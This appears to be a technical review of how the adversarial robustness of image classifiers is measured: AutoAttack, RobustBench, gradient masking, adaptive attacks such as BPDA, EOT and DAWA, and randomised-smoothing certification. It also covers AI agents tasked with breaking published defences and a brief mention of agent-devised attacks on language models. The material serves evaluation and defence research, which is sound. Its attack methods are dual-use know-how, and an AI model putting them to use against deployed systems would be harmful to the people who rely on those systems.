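| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
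| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

Any of the gradient attacks would have been enough for the first defence, which fits the conjecture about PGD. The other rows show why the attacks should be run together. Using only cross-entropy Auto-PGD would have nearly doubled the measured robust accuracy of the level-set defence. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack succeeded on most of the correctly classified images and FAB on none. The combined attacks also gave that model a lower robust accuracy than any single attack did.

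For all but one of 49 defended models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of PGD and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, passing on only the images that the model still labels correctly. This gives the worst case across the four attacks for each image. The settings are the same for every dataset, model and norm: 100 steps for each gradient-based run, nine target classes for each targeted attack, and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The user supplies the model, images, norm and ε, but doesn't choose the step size or when to stop the search, so can't weaken the evaluation by setting these badly.

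Fixed settings also prevent an evaluator from using more computation to run a harder test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to this and to the use of a single budget. They assembled sets of minimum-distance attacks that an evaluator can run at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model, then tested them on 13 models not used to select the attacks. At the largest size, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. Results were scored against the best result from the same pool of attacks that supplied the new sets, which probably favours the new sets a little. Under ℓ∞, the differences were mostly a fraction of a percentage point.

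A leaderboard that tests models at a single perturbation budget ε may rank them differently at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole robustness curve, as a share of the area given by using the best model for each image. This removes the need to choose ε, but adding a stronger model to the comparison can lower the other models' scores.

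### What RobustBench tests and what it turns away

RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard with ε = 0.5, and separate tables cover common corruptions. A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must normally share the trained model so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves.

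AutoAttack is not tailored to any particular defence, so Croce and colleagues admit only models on which a general attack is likely to work. Their first condition is that a model's gradients are generally nonzero. Some defences round pixel values to a few coarse levels, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero, but a larger permitted change may still flip the label. Testing such a model properly requires either a gradient-free attack, which tends to be weaker, or an attack written for that defence.

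The benchmark also excludes models with a random component. Such a model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition, and the noise makes slopes hard to estimate. The last condition excludes models that solve an optimisation problem every time they label an image, for instance by first searching for a cleaned-up version of it. An attacker would have to calculate slopes through the whole optimisation, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.

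These rules probably exclude some good defences as well as bad ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence. RobustBench's maintainers add that excluded defences, except those with a proof of robustness, often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much.

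A model can satisfy all three conditions and still get too high a score. The k-winners-take-all model, for example, scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40 per cent. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a search that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced, and outsiders can submit results for it. The maintainers describe AutoAttack and attacks tailored to one defence as complementary.

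### Reading the leaderboard

The rows below come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ at 8/255. Rank follows the last column.

| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16 | Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
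| 79 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary model has the highest clean accuracy of the five but zero robust accuracy. The model with the highest robust accuracy comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, with ten steps of PGD on each training image. It still mislabels more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

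*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes a modification that developers can add to a trained model without retraining it. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of each channel of internal values over the training set, then insert a small operation before each activation function. The operation replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged. If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the threshold is a quarter of the standard deviation, a value of 0.43 becomes 0.40 and a value of 0.47 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

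Adding MeanSparse raised the leading model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, a record. But the operation has zero slope near the mean, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They still argue that the gain is real, since it also appeared under black-box attacks, and they report that attacks designed with knowledge of MeanSparse reduced it only slightly.

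The later result on the leaderboard contradicts them. It comes from a version of Auto-PGD that runs the model as normal in the forward direction but replaces the flat operation with a smooth function when calculating gradients. This lowered robust accuracy to 73.10 per cent, below that of the unmodified model. Another CIFAR-10 model scored 71.07 per cent without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, it scored 72.08 per cent under AutoAttack but 68.94 under the altered attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, where MeanSparse also ranks second, it scored 44.78 per cent under AutoAttack and 42.25 under the altered attack, compared with 42.66 for the model it modifies.

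First and second place differ by only 0.61 and 0.41 percentage points, and whether such small gaps are meaningful is a separate statistical question. It is clearer that the record disappeared. The table doesn't mark the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable, so the Square Attack warning did not detect the problem.

Reading only the AutoAttack column will therefore give the wrong leader. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, ranks models by that column and calls MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10. The order at the top otherwise appears stable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, lists the same first-placed models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the April tables, and Bunzel, writing in July, found no entry newer than 2024.

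### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

The leaderboard lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but not the score a similar model would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference from ordinary training for 186 RobustBench models, comparing them with the best ordinary classifier on record for the dataset, which may have a quite different design, and with an ordinary model of the same architecture.

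The matched comparison uses published accuracies, which Bunzel collected by hand from model libraries and the original architecture papers. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 models and used a related architecture as a proxy for another 94. For example, the reference for a WideResNet-70-16 is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Two models had no usable match. The gaps in the table are averages, in percentage points.

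| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

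Comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, instead of with the best ordinary model, reduces the accuracy gap by 37 to 55 per cent, depending on the leaderboard, so much of the original gap is not due to adversarial training. The remaining gap is still large, particularly on CIFAR-100, though only ten models there have an exact architecture match.

The matched comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel says it does. The ordinary models come from different laboratories with different training procedures, and many of the robust ones were trained on millions of extra or synthetic images that their counterparts never had. If the extra data raised clean accuracy, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by more than the table shows. Isolating the effect would require training each architecture on the same data with and without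 adversarial training, which Bunzel leaves to future work.

The averages also mix old models with new ones. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest AutoAttack scores under ℓ∞ average 93.65 per cent clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The leader is 5.8 points below that model, but only 1.1 points below the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench's table. At the other extreme, a small network has 44.73 per cent clean accuracy, almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. Its developers accepted that loss so that they could prove its robustness. They certified a robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and AutoAttack measured 32.64 per cent, so the true figure lies between the two.

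### The objection that the attacks are easy to detect

We might learn little about deployed systems from a leaderboard score if those systems could reject the altered images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues this from an experiment in which the researchers attacked an ordinary, undefended network in six ways and trained a detector to tell the altered images from clean ones. The detector used each image's Fourier spectrum, which describes how much fine and coarse pattern the image contains. Adversarial changes that look like random speckle to a person tend to leave a strong signal in the spectrum.

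They then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and also escaped the detector:

success rate under detection = attack success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended classifier on every image, but the best version of the image-only detector caught every attacked image, so AutoAttack's success rate under detection was zero. Two older attacks that search for very small changes, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, had success rates under detection of 53 and 43 per cent. AutoAttack still did poorly when ε was lowered.

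Higher resolution made AutoAttack easier to detect. On downscaled ImageNet images, its success rate under detection fell from 11 per cent at 32 × 32 pixels to 4 per cent at 64 × 64, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's rate barely changed (48 and 46 per cent). The researchers conclude that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that results on tiny images may not apply to practical vision systems. They worry that the benchmark could hold back defences that would work in practice.

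However, the success rate under detection doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would score perfectly. The paper's other figures imply that, if clean and altered images were equally common in the test, the detector also rejected about 8 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 images. The average robust model loses about as much clean accuracy compared with its matched architecture, so replacing adversarial training with this kind of detection doesn't avoid the loss on clean images.

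A more serious weakness is that the attacker in this experiment didn't know about the detector. All six attacks targeted only the classifier, while the detector was trained on examples of the same attacks it would face. Under the full-knowledge threat model that Carlini and colleagues recommend, the detector is part of the defence, and the attacker looks for a change that both fools the classifier and passes the detector as clean. One version of the detector feeds the Fourier spectrum into logistic regression, which has usable gradients, so an attacker could add its output to the loss function and run PGD on both together. The paper reports no attack of this kind. Its results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect when the attacker doesn't try to evade detection, but leave open how well the detector would work against an attacker who does.

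*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, nevertheless cites the objection as one reason for testing with PGD and the one-step attack instead of AutoAttack. But the detector in the original experiment also caught every CIFAR-10 image altered by either of those attacks. The study's better reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10 per cent accuracy, which leaves little to compare.

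Defenders of the benchmark can also reply that it measures a stated mathematical property, so an altered image within the budget counts against a model whether or not a detector would catch it or a real attacker would choose it. Croce and colleagues claim little more for their leaderboard. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. The objection is therefore weak against the score itself, but much stronger against a buyer or regulator who uses it to predict attacks in the field.

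AutoAttack's critics suggested that 8/255 is too strong because it alters images beyond reasonable class boundaries, but they did not test this on people. Bartoldson and colleagues did, in a small trial using images that had fooled their leading model, and their results give the complaint better support. Some images no longer looked like their original label, including a picture of a horse that had changed enough for people to disagree with the label. The researchers estimate that about 10 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images are invalid in this way, although the budget is meant to keep the true label intact. A classifier that matched human judgement would then score about 90 per cent on this leaderboard, which is a fairer ceiling than 100 per cent for the leader's 73.71.

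## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Empirical robust accuracy rises as the attack gets weaker. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly but would mislabel 600 of those after some permitted change to each, so its true robust accuracy is 30 per cent. An attack that finds such a change for 480 of the 600 gives an empirical robust accuracy of 42 per cent, while one that finds it for only 60 gives 84 per cent. The score alone can't distinguish a strong model from a weak attack, so evaluators need separate evidence that the attack worked.

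Some evaluators knowingly weaken the attack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Every model in the study faced the same reduced test, so it is reasonable to compare them with each other, but not with models on the leaderboard. Gradient masking is a worse problem because evaluators may not notice it. It is any property of a defence that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

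### How a defence masks its gradients

A one-pixel image is enough to show the effect. A classifier computes a score that increases with the pixel's value, and labels the image "light" at 125 or above and "dark" below. A defence rounds the value to the nearest ten before classification. A pixel of 122 becomes 120, which is labelled "dark". An attacker with a budget of 8 needs to add only 3 to change the label to "light", because 125 rounds up to 130.

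PGD doesn't find it. Raising the pixel from 122 to 122.5 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the score doesn't move and its slope is exactly zero. PGD moves by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, and the pixel stays at 122 however many steps the attack takes. (A random start would cross the boundary about a third of the time here. In a real image, random changes to thousands of values mostly cancel, so it helps much less.)

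The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when running the model forwards, but treat it as doing nothing when calculating the slope. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack then follows the slope of the classifier itself, which points upwards. With a step size of 2, the pixel goes from 122 to 124 to 126, which rounds to 130. The attack that ended MeanSparse's record used the same idea.

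Random defences mask gradients in a different way, by adding fresh noise to every image. The slope then changes from one run to the next, and a step that helps against one draw of the noise may do nothing against another. Attackers respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which here means averaging the slope over many draws before each step. But if half the draws favour raising a pixel and half favour lowering it, the average can be close to zero, even though either change would work against half the draws. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that this conflict made EOT attacks ineffective against one family of random defences, and aimed their own attack at the vulnerable draws instead.

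A defence can also pass the image through a long chain of operations. The slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its parts. A hundred operations with a slope of 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so the gradient vanishes. If each slope is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, so the gradient explodes and small errors obscure the useful direction.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to each incoming image, then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to calculate them, and the randomness. BPDA is too crude here because a purifier does far more to an image than rounding does. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), one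 purification defence had a robust accuracy of 75.59 per cent on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 24.06 per cent under an attack that used the full gradient.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also faults earlier evaluations for testing only one random purification of each altered image. If an altered image fools the defence in 20 per cent of purifications, a single test will usually record a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. *DiffBreak* reports that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses when evaluators use correct gradients and test repeated purifications.

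Masking also arises by accident, as it has in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that uses no rounding, noise or purifier. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produced a jagged loss surface that made PGD less effective, and that these were the runs with overestimated robust accuracy. In one such run, two measures of masking changed sharply within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under ten steps of PGD barely changed.

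### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it is testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how published defences failed once researchers began to use such attacks systematically. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. Adaptive attacks got past all seven that relied on masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

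The corrections to reported robust accuracy can be large, as Croce and Hein showed for k-winners-take-all and Jacobian regularisation. The main exception is adversarial training, which has held up under adaptive evaluation, although it doesn't protect as well against threat models other than the one used in training.

The problem still occurs. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) re-tests a defence that gives a ten-class model twenty outputs, a real one and a dummy for each class. Training steers altered pictures of a cat towards "dummy cat", and either output counts as a prediction of "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other score above the true class's score, and the dummy's score is the easiest to raise. If the scores are 3 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 4 for dog, AutoAttack has met its objective, but the model's prediction is still "cat".

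DAWA pushes down both scores at once and puts more weight on the higher one. If z is the cat score and z′ the dummy's, the weight on the cat is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z − z′)))

and the dummy gets 1 − α. The constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts, and the attack worked best against one of the defences with c at about 2. For scores of 3 and 5, α is then 0.018, so nearly all the effort goes into lowering the dummy. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three versions of adversarial training with dummy classes added.

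| Base method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training | 89.51 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

A chart in the same paper gives the first model 56.80 per cent under AutoAttack and 26.42 per cent under the longer DAWA run, a similar fall. The first and third models end up well below the 44.04 per cent that Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training scores on RobustBench, though the networks differ.

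In newer applications, weak attacks still make defences look stronger than they are. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. JPEG compression and added noise seemed to protect the agents from an attacker who didn't know about these defences, but an attacker who applied BPDA to the compression and averaged over two noise draws per step removed most of that protection. The same problem occurs in privacy research on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had tested defences that alter the gradients with fixed attacks at fixed settings, and that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private data.

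### Handing the work to AI agents

Tailoring an attack to each new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI agents (language models that write and run code). *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and asks it for altered images. The benchmark has 51 real implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. A defence counts as broken when its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy, so a broken defence may still classify some of the altered images correctly.

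Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps. Their preprint of March 2025 shows how far the best agent on real code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51 real defences:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Take one useful step along the gradient | 13 |
| Extend this to a working multi-step attack | 11 |

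Most of the failures happened before any attack began. Twenty defences never ran in usable form, and nine more contained an operation that the agent couldn't replace with a differentiable one. In one case the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for guiding an attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

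In the July conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an ensemble of agents broke 37 per cent of the real defences and 87 per cent of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the real defences. These are mid-2025 models, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that devised better algorithms for attacking language models than the existing ones, and argues that agent-driven attacks should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

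The proposal is sensible as a minimum, since an attempt in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. But an agent can fail just because a library is outdated, so its failure is poor evidence that a defence is robust.

### Checks that reveal a failing attack

Evaluators can catch many weak attacks with a few inexpensive tests, most of which appear in the 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues.

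| Check | Healthy result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on ε | Success on every image | Faulty code, or gradients that lead nowhere |
| Raise ε in stages | Success rises and never falls | A search that gets stuck, or a step size that doesn't suit the budget |
| Add steps | Success rises, then levels off | Too few steps if it is still rising; masking if one step beats many |
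| Compare with a black-box attack | The white-box attack does at least as well | Misleading gradients |
| Plot the loss at each step | The loss rises and settles | Zero slope if it is flat from the start; a poor step size if it jumps about |
| Restart from new random points | Few additional errors | Many poor local maxima, so one run is not enough |

The first check works because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry, so success must be possible on every image unless the model gives them all the same label. The second works because every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255. The fourth works because an attacker who has the model can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box attack is faulty. AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack applies this check automatically.

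Against the rounding defence, PGD without a random start would fail nearly all of these checks. The pixel stays at 122 whatever the budget or number of steps, the loss curve is flat, and a black-box attack that tries random values soon finds the error.

An attack that optimises the wrong objective can pass all the checks above, because its loss curve will still level off, and more steps will only bring it closer to the wrong answer. Against the first dummy-class model, robust accuracy was 62.71 per cent after 100 steps of PGD and 58.61 per cent after 4,900 steps of AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues report that DAWA typically did better than AutoAttack's final result within three steps, even though the PGD and AutoAttack figures suggest a search that had nearly levelled off.

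### One attack, two libraries

Even a well-designed attack may be badly implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original developers' code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, so that no attack could do better just by using more computation.

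The score, called optimality, compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let ρ be clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best combined result of all the attacks reaches zero accuracy. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best combined result)

An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and it scores 0. An attack that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 1. For example, if ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, then ρε₀ is 9. If the best combined area is 3 and the attack's own area is 4.5, its optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 0.75. The attack's final score is its average optimality over models.

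Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in its original code and about 26 per cent in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. ART restarts the attack five times, while the original runs it once, so ART's version used up its passes before it could search smaller budgets.

These percentages are not success rates. With no limit on ε, ART's version still succeeded on 98.8 per cent of images and the original on 100 per cent, so the unlimited-budget check would hardly have distinguished them. The low score also depends on the cap of 2,000 passes. An evaluator using one fixed ε, with computing time to spare, might well benefit from five restarts.

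An attack's original code can be weaker than a library's version of it. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD's original implementation had an optimality of 36.2 per cent under ℓ2 and 39.1 per cent under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library had 95.9 and 97 per cent. One difference between them was the loss function. Foolbox's version of the BB attack had a more obvious fault, which the first check is meant to catch: it succeeded on only 38 to 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on ε. No implementation reached 100 per cent optimality, which supports running several attacks.

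### Auto-ART's automatic screening

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines several checks in one program. Before running any long attack, the program checks for three signs of gradient masking: a large average slope at the test images, a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when it adds a little noise. It flags a model that shows at least two of these signs.

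In the paper's main result, the program caught 11 of 12 known cases of masking, or 92 per cent. The confidence interval is wide, from 64 to 100 per cent, and the paper doesn't list the 12 cases. More seriously, Talluri chose the slope threshold to reach 92 per cent on those same cases. The figure therefore measures how well the threshold fits known cases and can't be used to predict how many new ones the program would catch.

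The slope test also detects only one kind of masking. It is called the first-order stationarity condition, after a measure of whether an attack has converged, but the formula just averages the size of the gradient and flags values above 0.1. It would therefore catch exploding gradients but miss vanishing ones. The rounding defence, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, would get the best possible score. Noise wouldn't change that slope, so the defence would probably show only one of the three signs and pass.

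On ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, the slope test flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. The paper contains no independent evidence that either model masks its gradients. A second screening measure runs no attack. It uses 500 images to compare the distance between classes with the spread within them in the network's last internal layer. In the published table, it orders 42 of the 45 pairs of models as AutoAttack does, with a fraction of the computation, which makes it useful for a first sort. But Talluri calibrated its thresholds for agreement with AutoAttack on the same ten models, so it has not been shown to help where AutoAttack is wrong, as with dummy classes.

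The program also attacks each model under several norms. The developers of the same ten models had trained them against ℓ∞ changes. The models' robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over the norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but in the results, that gap is 11.2 points.) ℓ1 attacks reduced accuracy the most.

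The direction of this result is believable, since a budget in one norm doesn't allow every perturbation that a budget in another norm allows. Its size is hard to interpret because the paper lists four ℓ1 budgets, from 1 to 10, without specifying which one produced the 23.5-point drop. The paper also seems to take the lowest of the separate averages instead of the worst result for each image, which would make the true drop larger. All the evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

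### Why an adaptive attack can't prove robustness

A failed adaptive attack shows only that one search found no adversarial examples. Its designers may know the defence fully and still choose a poor objective or gradient approximation.

An attack can take account of how a defence works and still be too weak, as repeated evaluations of DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence from 2022, show. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack that estimated the gradient using a memory-saving shortcut and averaged over random draws. In 2023, two groups judged that attack flawed. One replaced it with a better approximation that used fewer denoising steps, and the other calculated the full gradient by taking more time to save memory. *ADBM* (2024) then found these evaluations insufficient too. Anyone who had stopped at the first or second of these three adaptive attacks would have reported too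 high a score.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a model is robust, and they are stronger evidence when many people with no stake in the defence have tried. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy first reported for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model by only three percentage points, and by April 2026 no recorded attack had lowered it further. The true value is unlikely to be far lower. But the images that the model still classifies correctly have been tested only against the changes someone has tried, and ruling out the rest requires a mathematical proof.

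## Proved robustness and official certification

Researchers certify an image by proving that no permitted change to it can make a model give the wrong label. Regulators and testing bodies certify a product by finding that it meets official requirements. Some researchers also use "certify" for testing a model with attacks. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, ask how far we can trust the tests "used to certify adversarial robustness", by which they mean attacks. A failed attack is not a proof, and it counts towards official approval only if the requirements call for such a test.

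### Exact and bound-based verification

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides verifiers, the programs that try to prove a label safe, into exact and conservative ones. An exact verifier always determines whether the label is safe, usually by turning the network into a large set of logical or arithmetic constraints and solving them. In 2019, no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. A conservative verifier either proves the label safe or returns no answer, and it may return no answer even when the label is safe.

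Many conservative verifiers calculate bounds on each internal value of the network, layer by layer. Suppose a network computes two values, a and b, which both equal the change x in one pixel, and gives the right label whenever 1.5 + a − b is above zero. Since a and b cancel, the result is always 1.5. But if x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a verifier that records only the range of each value calculates a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and cannot certify the label. If it splits the range of x at zero and checks each half separately, the lower bound is 0.5 on both halves, which proves that the label is right for every x in the range.

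*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which bounds internal values with linear functions of the input. This keeps track of dependencies between those values, such as a = b. Where the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. With enough splitting, the method becomes exact, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

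### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's internal values, so it works with networks of any size. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g, which gives the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The second part of the formula means that each pixel value gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images often mislabels noisy ones.

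Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that f gives the most common label under this noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

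The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a change δ. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy images by the same amount. The damage is greatest if f's wrong labels all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the cloud then moves straight towards them. In that worst case, the probability of the original label falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

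If a classifier returns its top label with probability p = 0.9 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.2 to the input can lower that probability to about 0.69, and a change of 0.32 can lower it to one half, where the label may switch. Cohen and colleagues proved that no radius larger than this can be certified if the evaluator knows only the class probabilities under noise.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 is small when spread over a whole image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives an ℓ2 size of ε√3,072, or about 55.4ε. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.32/55.4, or about 1.5/255, compared with RobustBench's budget of 8/255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the same radius guarantees robustness only up to about 0.2/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

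### Sampling, abstention and confidence

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first label 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label. They then label 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains, and the image counts as uncertified.

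If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9 per cent lower bound on p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, slightly below the 0.32 calculated above. If there are only 100 copies and 90 get the same label, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius falls to 0.19. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays just below 1, which limits the radius to about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Certifying 8/255 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 this way would need a radius of 1.74.

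The 99.9 per cent confidence level applies to each image separately, so for any one image there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the program returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier g can be fooled. Across 10,000 images, that allows up to ten wrong certificates on average. Certified accuracy from smoothing is therefore a lower bound with high probability, whereas a correct bound-based proof has no such chance of error.

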